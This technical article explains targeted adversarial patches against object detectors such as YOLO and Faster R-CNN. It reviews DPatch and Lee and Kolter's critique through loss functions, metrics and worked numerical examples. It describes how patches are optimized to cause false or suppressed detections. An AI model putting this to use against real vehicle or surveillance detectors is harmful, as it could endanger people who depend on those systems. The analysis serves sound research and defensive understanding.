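# Targeted adversarial patches on object detectors: why they create false detections without hiding real objects

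## How an object detector reports objects, and what a patch can change

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles and surveillance systems rely on object detectors. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to cause a model to make mistakes. It can be a printed sticker in the scene or a square pasted into the image file. The patch is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which class the model should report, called the target class.

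Work on trained patches of this kind began with image classifiers in 2017. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to detectors and claimed that a small targeted patch makes a detector report only the patch. Other researchers dispute that claim. Inside a detector, producing a false box on the patch and losing a real car elsewhere in the picture are separate events, so the first need not cause the second.

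### One answer against a list

A classifier outputs a probability for every class it knows. The probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one class lowers the combined probability of the others. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that when a picture holds several objects, the classifier gives only the class of the most dominant one.

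Brown, Mané and colleagues exploited this in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the new image "toaster" with 99% confidence, which left at most 1% for "banana" although the banana was still there.

A detector scores many candidate boxes and reports every one that scores high enough, so it can report a toaster at 99% over the patch and a banana at 97% next to it. To remove the banana, the patch would have to lower the scores of the banana's own boxes. A patch could do this, since in some detectors pixels outside a box help determine its label, as Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) note in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. But making the detector recognize a toaster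 doesn't automatically lower the banana's scores.

### YOLO: all boxes in one pass

One-stage detectors produce all their boxes in a single run of one neural network. The original YOLO model, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, for a total of 98. Each box consists of five numbers: two for its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The model also predicts a probability for each of 20 classes in every cell, assuming the cell contains an object. A box's score for a class is its confidence multiplied by that class's probability. The network computes every box from features of the entire image, so even a distant patch could affect any score.

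Later versions of YOLO have more boxes. The YOLOv2 model that Eykholt and colleagues attacked has 19 × 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 in all. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) predicts boxes at three scales. It gives each box an objectness score, for whether the box holds any object, and a separate yes-or-no score for each class. A high score for one class therefore doesn't lower the others, even in the same box, so "woman" and "person" can both score high.

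Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the boxes and labels that human annotators drew. The original YOLO loss has five terms:

- the error in the position of the box;
- the error in its width and height;
- the confidence error of boxes that should hold an object;
- the confidence error of boxes that should hold none;
- the error in the class probabilities.

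Only one box is "responsible" for each real object. It belongs to the cell containing the object's centre and, among that cell's boxes, has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In the training loss, Redmon and colleagues multiply the position and size terms by 5 and the no-object term by 0.5. Most cells are empty, and without the lower weight their combined effect of pushing confidence scores towards zero could outweigh the training signal from cells that contain objects.

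Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, condense the losses of modern detectors into three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{bbox}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

for objectness, box and class. The parts don't apply everywhere. In YOLOv3 a box that training has not assigned to any object incurs a loss for its objectness only, and none for its coordinates or class. An attacker who trains a patch typically works with the same loss, but changes the patch's pixels where ordinary training changes the weights. The attack therefore inherits this asymmetry, and much of the argument over DPatch turns on it.

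### Faster R-CNN: propose, then classify

Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a stack of convolutional layers turns the image into a coarse feature map. A small region proposal network slides over this map. At each position, it outputs an objectness score and four box corrections for each of nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 region proposals, and at test time the detector passes up to 300 of the best to the second stage. This stage labels each proposal with a class or as "background" and adjusts its box again.

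Each stage of Faster R-CNN has its own loss. The proposal network's loss penalizes misclassifying an anchor as object or background, and it penalizes a badly placed box only where the anchor matches a real object. An anchor matches if its IoU with a real box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every real box is below 0.3, and the loss excludes the anchors in between. The second stage's loss has a class term and a box term. A patch could therefore make Faster R-CNN miss an object either by keeping every good proposal from reaching the second stage or by getting the proposal classified as background there.

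Distance from the patch matters more here than in the first YOLO. Ren and colleagues report that each position of the proposal network receives input from a window 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the convolutional layers used, in an image whose shorter side is 600 pixels. With those layers, a patch in one corner cannot directly change the objectness score of an anchor in the opposite corner.

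### From candidates to the final list

The detector applies two filters to its candidate boxes before reporting objects to the user. The first is a confidence threshold. YOLOv2 drops a box if its confidence times the probability of its most likely class falls below a set value. Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as the default and used 0.1 in their own experiments. An object that scores 0.95 needs a much larger drop in score to disappear from the output than one just above the threshold.

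Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates, since several boxes often land on the same object. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. NMS gives a patch little help in hiding objects, because a very confident box over the patch deletes only boxes that overlap it. The box around a pedestrian on the other side of the road remains.

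### The possible errors in one street scene

Take a photograph with a car, a pedestrian and a stop sign, and suppose that the detector finds all three. An attacker now tapes a patch with the target class "bus" to a blank wall. Any of the following might happen, alone or together:

- A bus box appears on the wall. This is a false detection (a false positive), and an attack that aims at it is a creation attack.
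- The pedestrian's box disappears. This is suppression (a false negative that the patch has caused).
- The box on the stop sign stays where it was, but its label changes to "umbrella". The object is relabelled.
- The car is still a "car", but the box has slid half off it. The box is misplaced.

Attack papers use different names for these. Eykholt and colleagues refer to creation and disappearance attacks, while Chow and colleagues refer to object-fabrication, object-vanishing and object-mislabeling attacks.

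*TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sorts errors more finely, into six types. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, lists the usual cut-offs. A box with an IoU below 0.1 against every real object is a background error, as the bus on the wall would be. A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localization error, and a box of the wrong class with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a classification error. The other types are boxes wrong in both respects, duplicates, and missed objects. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) notes that the missed category counts real objects, whereas the others count predictions. The number of false detections therefore doesn't show how many objects were missed. A missed object also wasn't necessarily suppressed by the patch,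 because the detector may have missed it before the patch was there.

### The metrics, with one small count

A detector's box counts as correct if its IoU with the object's true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose a car fills a box of 100 × 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but lies 20 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detector's box counts as correct. If it lay 50 pixels to the right, the IoU would be 0.33, and the car would count as not found.

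Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector reports five car boxes. The scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, matching each to an unmatched car.

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

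Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here three of five. Recall is the share of real objects found, here three of four. Average precision (AP) summarizes the table in one number. It is the average, over several evenly spaced recall levels, of the highest precision achieved at that recall or higher. Real benchmarks use more levels, but with four, at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, and the AP is 0.69. The last value is 0 because the detector never finds the fourth car.

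Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Mean average recall (mAR) averages recall over classes and over several IoU thresholds. If only two of the three correct boxes above reach an IoU of 0.75, recall at that stricter threshold is 0.50, and averaging it with the recall of 0.75 at the looser threshold gives 0.625.

These numbers depend on the confidence threshold as well as the detector. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) tested one YOLOv3 model without a patch on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. Its mAP was 55.4% at a confidence threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. AP also combines missed objects and false boxes in one score, so it is an awkward measure of suppression.

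### How attackers train a patch

Brown and colleagues set the pattern that later work follows. They start with an arbitrary patch, paste it at a random place, size and angle into a random training image, and ask the classifier for the probability of "toaster". They then change the patch's pixels slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeat. In symbols, the finished patch is

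$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. (Liu and colleagues, in retelling this formula, call $\hat{y}$ the true label. It is the attacker's.)

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this averaging over random conditions, which is called expectation over transformation. A pattern that works only at one angle and in one light does little to improve the average, so the optimization favours patterns that keep working when the view changes. Lee and Kolter, for instance, tilt their patch by up to 5 degrees, turn it by up to 10 degrees, scale it to between 80 and 120 pixels a side, vary its brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6, and place it anywhere in the image.

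If black is 0 and white is 1, an update can easily push a pixel to 1.7 or −0.4, values that an image can't hold and a printer can't print. Clipping sets these back to 1 and 0 after each update. Without it, the optimizer works with inputs that no camera could produce. Lee and Kolter's first criticism of DPatch is that it omits this step.

A test is white-box if it attacks the model that the patch was trained on, and black-box if it attacks a different one. Brown and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They trained patches on up to five classifiers together, and for the black-box test they trained on four and attacked the fifth. Some papers use "black-box" differently. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), it describes an attacker who can see the target model's scores but not its inner workings.

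### The classifier patch meets a detector

Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch lies and to treat the rest of the picture as before. They ran no experiments on detectors, although *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) credits them with fooling some.

Earlier work had suggested that attacks on classifiers would transfer poorly to detectors. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on images and videos of stop signs that another team had altered to fool a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, and Lu and colleagues concluded that there was not yet evidence of a physical pattern that fools a detector. Less than a year later, Eykholt and colleagues trained a poster against YOLOv2. Placed over a stop sign, it kept the detector from recognizing the sign in 85.6% of indoor video frames and 72.5% of outdoor ones. In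 a black-box test on Faster R-CNN, the figures were 85.9% and 40.2%. However, the poster covered the sign it was meant to hide, which is much easier than hiding a sign with a patch on a wall across the street.

Liu and colleagues then pasted the 2017 patch, with "toaster" as its target class, into a scene with several objects, and Faster R-CNN still recognized all of them. They attribute this to the number of targets. A detector first locates objects of many sizes in many places and then classifies them, which they estimate leaves about 20,000 regions to classify. That figure is consistent with the number of anchors. Only about 300 proposals reach the classification stage at test time, but that is still far more than the single output of an image classifier. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give much the same reason why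 classifier patches usually fail on detectors.

The demonstration is a single illustrated scene rather than a measurement, and it supports only the second half of the prediction, that the rest of the image stays as it was. It is poor evidence on whether a detector would report the toaster. The main experiments in *DPATCH* use the Pascal VOC dataset, whose 20 classes do not include a toaster, so a detector trained on them could not have reported one whatever the patch looked like. The patch also had not been trained on a detector. Because it failed, Liu and colleagues trained a patch on a detector, using a loss that covers both the box and the class.

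## The claim that a targeted patch becomes the only thing detected

Liu and colleagues, who named their patch DPatch, write that under a targeted attack the detector "can only detect the DPATCH but ignore any other objects on the image". If that were true, the detector in the street scene would report a bus and nothing else.

Liu and colleagues circulated the paper in 2018 and published it in the *CEUR Workshop Proceedings* in 2019. Its experiments support the claim well for some target classes and poorly for others.

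### The argument from region proposals

In Faster R-CNN, an object without a region proposal never reaches the second stage. Liu and colleagues therefore try to make the patch's region the only valid proposal, so that the detector rejects every other candidate as empty. If this works, the second stage classifies only the patch and outputs the target class.

The plan addresses the large number of regions, which Liu and colleagues blamed for the failure of the 2017 patch. An attacker who controls the proposals doesn't have to change the label of each car and pedestrian separately. The limit of 300 proposals at test time also helps their case, though they don't mention it. A patch that produced 300 proposals with higher objectness scores than the real objects would crowd those objects out, even if the objects' scores stayed the same. The 300 would have to differ from one another, because non-maximum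 suppression removes near-duplicates before the detector picks the top 300.

YOLO has no proposal stage, so Liu and colleagues instead want the grid cell containing the patch to have a higher confidence score than the cells containing normal objects. That isn't enough to hide those objects because, as with the banana beside the toaster, a real object disappears only if its own score drops.

The claim rests partly on a mistaken idea carried over from classifiers, that a detector finds the most "salient" object in an image and that a patch can be more salient than the real objects.

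### A label with one box

Liu and colleagues train a targeted patch much as Brown and colleagues trained theirs, except that each update lowers a detector's loss against a false label. The finished patch is

$$\hat{P}_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\right]$$

where $A$ again pastes the patch $P$ into the image $x$, here at position $s$, and $L$ is the detector's loss. The false label consists of the target class $y_t$ and a box $B_t$ that coincides with the patch. For a patch of 40 × 40 pixels in the top left corner with the target class "person", the whole label is [0, 0, 40, 40, 15]. The first four numbers give the position and size of the box, and 15 is the number of "person" in the list of classes.

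The best mathematical support for the claim is that the label leaves out the real objects. Suppose the image shows a horse. An anchor on the horse doesn't overlap $B_t$, so the loss of Faster R-CNN treats it as background and penalizes the proposal network for giving it a high objectness score. The loss also penalizes the second stage for labelling that region "horse". In YOLO, the centre of the patch lies in one grid cell, and the label marks all the other cells as empty, including the one at the centre of the horse. With either detector, lowering the horse's scores lowers the loss, so the targeted objective creates some pressure to suppress the horse as well as to produce the false detection. Lee and Kolter later argued that this pressure is weak.

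For the untargeted patch, Liu and colleagues give a different formula:

$$\hat{P}_u = \arg\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L(A(x,s,P);\, \hat{y}, \hat{B})\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{B}$ are the true classes and boxes. The loss rises when the detector misses the horse, so this objective directly rewards suppression.

However, their description of the training doesn't match the formula. They describe placing a single box at the patch, exactly as in the targeted attack, and setting its class to 0. "Person" is the fifteenth class in their tables and has the number 15, so the numbering starts at 1 and 0 stands for none of the 20 classes. In Faster R-CNN, 0 would normally mean "background". Training a patch towards that label differs from maximizing the loss on the true labels, because it doesn't use the horse or its box. Lee and Kolter also take the DPatch update to need a target label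 for both targeted and untargeted attacks. It is unclear which procedure produced the untargeted results, so they are poor evidence of what either objective does.

### Near-total loss with "tv" as the target class

Liu and colleagues attacked two detectors trained on Pascal VOC 2007, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Their YOLO used a 10 × 10 grid instead of the original 7 × 7, which they say didn't affect its performance. In most tests, their Faster R-CNN was built on ResNet101, a 101-layer image network. They tried patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels a side and trained the targeted ones for about 200,000 iterations.

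Their main example is a 20 × 20 pixel patch with the target class "tv", which they pasted into the top left corner of every test image. It would cover about 0.2% of a 500 × 375 pixel photograph. They show four pictures in which Faster R-CNN's only detection is "tv", with a probability of 0.997 in one and 1.000 in the other three. Over the whole test set, the detector's mAP fell from 75.10% to 0.98%. Most of the drop came in the first 40,000 training iterations, and training beyond about 180,000 did not lower mAP further.

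A targeted patch did almost as much damage to YOLO. In the YOLO example, the target class is "person" and the image contains horses. With the patch, YOLO detects only "person" and misses the horses.

The table below gives the mAP that remained with each kind of patch.

| Patch | mAP of Faster R-CNN (%) | mAP of YOLO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Targeted, trained on the same detector | 0.98 | 1.85 |
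| Untargeted, trained on the same detector | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, trained on the COCO dataset | 28.00 | 24.34 |

Two of these averages don't match the class values that Liu and colleagues print beside them. For the untargeted patch on YOLO, the table gives an average of 0.00%, but seven classes have an AP of 9.10% and several others lie between 0.40% and 1.50%, so the mean of all 20 is 3.4%. Lee and Kolter cite the result as 3.4%, which suggests that they calculated the mean themselves or saw a corrected figure. For the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN, the table gives 0.98%, but the class values average 1.4%. Liu and colleagues also write that the untargeted patch reduces Faster R-CNN's average to 0, but their table gives 2.90%, which matches the class values.

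According to the abstract, DPatch lowers the mAP of both detectors below 1%. For Faster R-CNN, a patch with the target class "cow" supports this, since its reported mAP of 0.38% matches its class values. For YOLO, the only figure below 1% that passes this check is the 0.02% for a patch trained on Faster R-CNN. The errors don't change the general conclusion about these patches, because a detector with an mAP of 3% is nearly as useless as one with 0%. But they are a reason to give little weight to small differences between rows.

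Patch size also made only a small difference. With "cow" as the target class, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 0.38% with a 20-pixel patch, 0.36% with a 40-pixel patch and 0.29% with an 80-pixel patch. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger patches work better. The results are in the order they expected, but the smallest patch had already reduced mAP almost to zero, so this was a poor test of size. A less effective target class would have left room for a difference to show.

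### Where the proposals gathered

Low mAP shows that the detector stopped giving correct answers, but not why. To show why, Liu and colleagues mapped the detector's region proposals. They pasted a patch into the upper left corner of each test image, ran the detector, and counted how often proposals fell in each part of the image. They then made the same map without the patch.

Without the patch, YOLO's boxes were spread over the whole grid, but with it they gathered in the first two grid squares, where the patch lies. YOLO doesn't make proposals in the strict sense, so these are presumably its high-scoring boxes. The map for Faster R-CNN shows a similar shift towards the patch. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPatch works by occupying all of the proposals, leaving none for normal objects.

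The maps support part of this claim. They show that the patch changes the detector's processing before classification, so it does more than alter the final label. They also fit the plan Liu and colleagues set out in advance.

But it is an overstatement to say that "all" proposals fall on the patch. The paper's own description of the Faster R-CNN maps is that proposals fall there "more frequently" than elsewhere, and an object needs only one good proposal to reach the second stage. If 270 of 300 proposals were on the patch, the remaining 30 could still cover the three objects in the street scene several times over. The maps add up proposals over the whole test set, so they can't show whether a particular car kept a proposal.

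Comparing maps for a more effective patch and a less effective one would have been more useful. Some DPatches left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of around 1%, while others left it with 25% or more. If the proposals gathered on the patch only in the first group, this would be good evidence that the gathering causes the suppression. Equal gathering in both groups would be evidence against it. Liu and colleagues don't publish that comparison or give the target class of the patch behind the maps.

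### Transfer to other detectors and other training data

DPatch is trained with white-box access, although Liu and colleagues call it a black-box attack. Only their transfer test, which used a patch trained on one detector against the other, is black-box.

These patches worked well even against detectors they were not trained on. A "person" patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, and a patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02%. A patch trained on YOLO itself reduced YOLO's mAP only to 1.85%, although one would expect a patch to work best against the model it was trained on.

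The patches may have transferred between detectors partly because their pixel values weren't clipped, which Sharma and colleagues call a fundamental flaw. Values far outside the normal range might disrupt almost any network, whichever detector the attacker had trained them on. This can't be the whole explanation, because the patches transferred much less well between datasets. When Liu and colleagues trained an untargeted patch with COCO and tested it on detectors trained on Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN still had an mAP of 28.00% and YOLO had 24.34%. If extreme pixel values were enough, the COCO patch should have done as much damage as the others.

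Sharma and colleagues describe the transfer across datasets as decent. That is fair in that both detectors lost more than half of their mAP, but they also kept a good deal of their accuracy when the patch was made without the right training data. From tests on two detectors, both from before 2018, Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker who knows the dataset can attack any detector with a patch of any class in it.

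Researchers still use DPatch as a baseline attack, but its effects on newer models have been smaller and less consistent. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured how much DPatch lowered a detector's confidence in a chosen object. On YOLOv3, the average reduction was 19.8% for patches trained and applied digitally and 35.6% for patches trained and applied physically. The digital patch lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a car by 16.5%, and the physical patch lowered it by 84.3%. For a stop sign, the digital patch lowered confidence by at most 12.1% on any detector, while the physical patch eliminated YOLOv3's confidence entirely. Neither patch greatly reduced the confidence of SSD, another one-stage detector, in the car. Both patches eliminated the confidence of YOLOv11, a much later model, in a cup.

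These figures aren't comparable with mAP because each concerns a single object, but they show how much the effect can depend on the object and the detector. A reduction of 19.8% would lower a box's confidence from 0.95 to about 0.76, still far above the usual thresholds.

### The patches for "bike" and "boat"

The original paper contains the results that fit the claim least well. Liu and colleagues trained patches for four target classes against Faster R-CNN, each for 200,000 iterations. The cow and tv patches reduced mAP to 0.38% and 0.98%, but the bike patch reduced it to about 25% and the boat patch to only 33.50%.

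The class values for "bike" show what remained. The table sets some of them beside the values for "tv" and those without a patch.

| Class | AP without a patch (%) | AP with the "tv" patch (%) | AP with the "bike" patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 80.20 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Bottle | 61.50 | 0.00 | 8.68 |
| Person | 78.60 | 9.09 | 23.02 |
| Plane | 74.80 | 0.02 | 25.66 |
| TV | 73.70 | 0.00 | 32.16 |
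| Cat | 86.40 | 0.61 | 38.97 |
| Train | 76.60 | 0.00 | 41.09 |

With the "bike" patch in the picture, Faster R-CNN still detected cats, trains and planes, so the patch was not the only thing detected. The patch lowered the AP for cats from 86% to 39%, but the detector couldn't have reached 39% without finding roughly two in five cats, in about the right place and with the right label.

The AP for bikes themselves is 0.03%, much lower than for the other classes. This may be mostly due to false detections rather than hidden bikes. The patch makes the detector report a false bike in image after image, and if those boxes have high confidence, they rank above the real bikes and ruin the precision for that class. The AP would then collapse even if the detector still found every real bike. With the "cow" patch, cows instead had the highest AP of any class, at 4.57%. Liu and colleagues don't comment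 on either result.

They also don't explain why the target classes differ so much, beyond noting that training went more smoothly for some than for others. The box-position part of the loss fell easily for "tv" but not for "bike" or "person". With the "bike" patch, the class part of the loss had fallen to almost zero after about 100,000 iterations, while the box part was still fairly high after 200,000. The detector had learned nothing new, but the patch had become something that it labelled "bike" without being able to draw a proper box around it.

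A defender of the original claim could argue that the "bike" patch was unfinished, and that Faster R-CNN would have stopped reporting cats once further training let it place the false bike as accurately as the false television. Liu and colleagues never tested this because they considered further training unnecessary. In their YOLO example, the "person" patch also had badly placed boxes, yet the horses disappeared, so suppression doesn't always require accurate placement. This counts somewhat against the argument but doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison involves two different detectors and a single picture.

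Chance is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues report one mAP for each target class and don't mention repeating the training from other random starting pixels. A second "boat" patch might have done better than the first, or a second "tv" patch might have done worse. One reported result for each of four classes isn't enough to conclude that televisions and cows make better targets in general, although Liu and colleagues recommend choosing them.

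All four patches were trained with the same objective, with only the class number in the label changed. Whatever the reason, two of them suppressed nearly all other detections and the other two only some. With the "bike" patch, the detector gave the patch the attacker's label but still detected many real objects.

### Misplaced boxes as successes

Liu and colleagues still count the "bike" patch as a success because their stated purpose is to disable the detector, and they measure success by how far mAP falls. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether the box on the patch is accurate, or whether the real objects are suppressed, relabelled or misplaced. In one of their pictures, an untargeted patch breaks YOLO's detection, but YOLO reports things other than the patch. It misses a bike and reports a sofa and a person, one of them in a box no bigger than a dot.

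The test of location has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues trained a 20 × 20 pixel "bike" patch at random positions and compared it with one fixed in the corner. The detector's mAP was 25.51% with the randomly placed patch and 25.14% with the fixed one, and the values for single classes were almost identical. They conclude that the attack works equally well anywhere in the image, and the results support that for this patch. But the "bike" patch left many objects detected, so the test can't show that a patch in any position would hide everything. They didn't compare positions for "tv" or "cow", the targets for which suppression was nearly complete.

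They also describe the effect differently when they explain this result. They write that the patch's region becomes the only valid proposal, which is the original claim that the other objects go unreported. But they then write that "all the detected objects will be misclassified as the targeted class", which would mean the detector still finds the cats and trains but calls them bikes. Neither description fits the accompanying table, where the AP for cats is 39%. It would have been zero if the detector had ignored every cat or called every cat a bike.

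## The reply that the objective rewards recognition, not hiding

Faster R-CNN labelled one DPatch "bike" but still detected cats and trains. In a 2019 workshop paper, Lee and Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University argue that DPatch's training objective makes this kind of outcome likely, though they only "suspect" that this is why it hides so little. They also propose a different objective, which hid much more than DPatch when they tested the two on YOLOv3.

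### One labelled box, one responsible cell

The false label contains only the patch's box, so a single YOLO grid cell is responsible for predicting it. The prediction that matches the patch adds objectness, box and class errors to the loss, while the predictions on real cars and pedestrians can add only an objectness error.

Lee and Kolter conclude that the responsible cell dominates the loss. If the attacker changes the patch until the detector recognizes it as a bus, the objectness, box and class errors in the patch's cell shrink together, and the loss falls steeply. If the detector still reports a pedestrian across the street, the loss includes a penalty for the pedestrian's objectness but none for its box or class. When that penalty is small, the optimizer can bring the loss close to its minimum while the detector reports nearly everything it reported before.

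Lee and Kolter's argument depends on how large this penalty is compared with the rest of the loss, which they don't calculate.

### A worked example with five real objects

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. For an input of 416 × 416 pixels, YOLOv3 uses grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 positions with three boxes at each, according to *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the YOLO family. That makes 3,549 positions and 10,647 predictions. The false label assigns one prediction to the patch and leaves 10,646 that should have an objectness of 0. (YOLOv3 also ignores any prediction that overlaps the labelled box by more than half without being the best match, but these are too few to matter here.)

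Suppose the image contains five real objects, and one prediction on each has an objectness of 0.9. With a logarithmic loss, a prediction whose objectness is $p$ but should be 0 adds $-\ln(1-p)$ to the loss. Each real object therefore adds $-\ln(0.1) = 2.30$, and the five together add 11.5. Early in training, the detector might give the patch an objectness of 0.01 and a score of 0.01 for the target class. Both should be 1, so each adds $-\ln(0.01) = 4.6$, for a total of 9.2. The example leaves out the box error and the scores for the other classes.

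The result depends on how the program combines the losses from the 10,646 predictions that should be empty. The real objects add 11.5 to the loss if the program sums them, but only 11.5 / 10,646, or about 0.001, if it averages them. The table gives the loss in four situations. "Recognizes" means both patch scores have risen to 0.99, and "misses" means the score in question is 0.01.

| What the detector does | Loss with summing | Loss with averaging |
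|---|---|---|
| Misses the patch, reports the five objects | 20.7 | 9.21 |
| Recognizes the patch, reports the five objects | 11.5 | 0.021 |
| Misses the patch, misses the five objects | 9.3 | 9.21 |
| Recognizes the patch, misses the five objects | 0.07 | 0.020 |

Lee and Kolter are right if the loss is averaged but wrong if it is summed. With averaging, recognizing the patch alone removes more than 99% of the loss, and hiding all five objects as well would remove only another 0.001. With summing, hiding the objects lowers the loss by more than recognition does.

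The slope of the loss also matters, because training follows it. With a logarithmic loss, the slope for a raw score (the number that the network squeezes into the range from 0 to 1) equals the gap between the final score and its label. In the summed version, the five real objects contribute a combined slope of 4.5 at the start, and the two patch scores contribute 1.98. In the averaged version, the real objects contribute about 0.0004. Even after the patch scores have reached 0.99, they still contribute 0.02, almost 50 times as much. The two contributions would be equal only when both patch scores reached about 0.9998.

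The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because detectors often place several high-scoring boxes on one object. With ten such boxes per object, the averaged loss would rise from 0.001 to about 0.01, still far below the 9.2 for an unrecognized patch.

### The weights in the YOLO papers and in common code

The original YOLO doesn't fit the argument well. Redmon and colleagues sum squared errors over all cells and boxes. With their no-object weight of 0.5, five objects with a confidence of 0.9 each would add 0.5 × 5 × 0.81, or about 2.0, to the loss. A patch with a confidence of 0.01 and a target-class probability of 0.01 would also add about 2.0, plus its box error. So the objective would reward hiding five objects about as much as recognizing the patch. The weight is meant to keep empty cells from outweighing the cells that contain objects, which is the reverse of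 the imbalance that Lee and Kolter describe.

The no-object weight varies between detectors. *LCDet* (2017) describes a detector for small embedded devices with a loss similar to YOLO's but a no-object weight of 1, which would double the loss from the five objects to about 4.0. Redmon and Farhadi don't state a no-object weight for YOLOv3.

One published implementation of YOLOv3, *YOLOv3 PyTorch*, multiplies the no-object term by 10 and the object and class terms by 1. Even with that larger weight, the no-object term would put little pressure on the patch to hide real objects. The code computes it with a standard PyTorch function that averages over its inputs by default, so the five objects would add only about 0.01 to the loss. A weight of 100 would raise that to 0.1. Whether the program sums or averages therefore matters far more than the weight.

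Lee and Kolter don't say which YOLOv3 code or weights they used. Their detector has an mAP of 55.4% without a patch. Ultralytics lists the same figure in the documentation for its YOLOv3 implementation, and 55.3% for the original program. Lee and Kolter may have used a version of the Ultralytics code, but a match to one decimal place is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which weights they used.

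It is also uncertain which loss Liu and colleagues used. The default 7 × 7 grid they mention fits the original YOLO, but Lee and Kolter call the model YOLOv2. If it was the original with its published loss, the false label pushed the detector to ignore the horses, and the near-total loss of mAP on YOLO is less surprising. The argument about the responsible cell therefore holds for some versions of YOLO, but not for targeted objectives in general.

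### Real objects rarely enter the loss of Faster R-CNN

Lee and Kolter's argument is about grid cells, but it also applies to Faster R-CNN, which has none. In one respect it applies more strongly, because Faster R-CNN computes its loss from a sample of the candidate boxes.

For each training image, Ren and colleagues draw 256 anchors at random from about 21,600 (nine at each of some 2,400 positions). Up to 128 can match a labelled object, and background anchors fill the remaining places. They don't use all the anchors because the background ones would then dominate the loss.

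Suppose an attacker trains a patch with this loss and five anchors match it. All five enter the sample, and the other 251 places go to background anchors from all over the image. The false label treats an anchor on a real horse as background. If every anchor is eligible, that anchor has about a 1 in 86 chance of entering the sample. Averaged over many updates, an anchor on the patch counts about 86 times as much as an anchor on the horse. The ratio is lower if the code discards some anchors before sampling, but the patch still has a large advantage.

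The second stage of Faster R-CNN comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which trains it on 64 proposals from each image. A quarter of them have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object. The rest are background examples, whose highest IoU with any labelled object is between 0.1 and 0.5. Girshick suggests that the lower limit of 0.1 concentrates training on difficult examples.

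If the patch is the attacker's only labelled object, this limit excludes a proposal around a horse on the far side of the picture from the second stage's loss, because the proposal has an IoU of 0 with the patch. The false label implies that the horse is background, but the loss doesn't penalize the detector for calling it a horse. Code with a lower limit of 0 would restore the penalty, and Liu and colleagues don't say which limit their code used.

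If the training followed the 2015 rules, the objective rewarded hiding the horse only through the occasional anchor in the proposal network's sample. That would explain why the "bike" patch left so much detected, but it makes it hard to explain why the "tv" and "cow" patches reduced mAP almost to zero. Something else probably disrupted the detector, and pixel values outside the normal range are an obvious candidate. The YOLOv3 experiments give some evidence on this.

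### Maximizing the loss on the true labels

Lee and Kolter drop the false label and train the patch to maximize the detector's loss on the true boxes and classes. Liu and colleagues print essentially the same untargeted formula but don't follow it in training.

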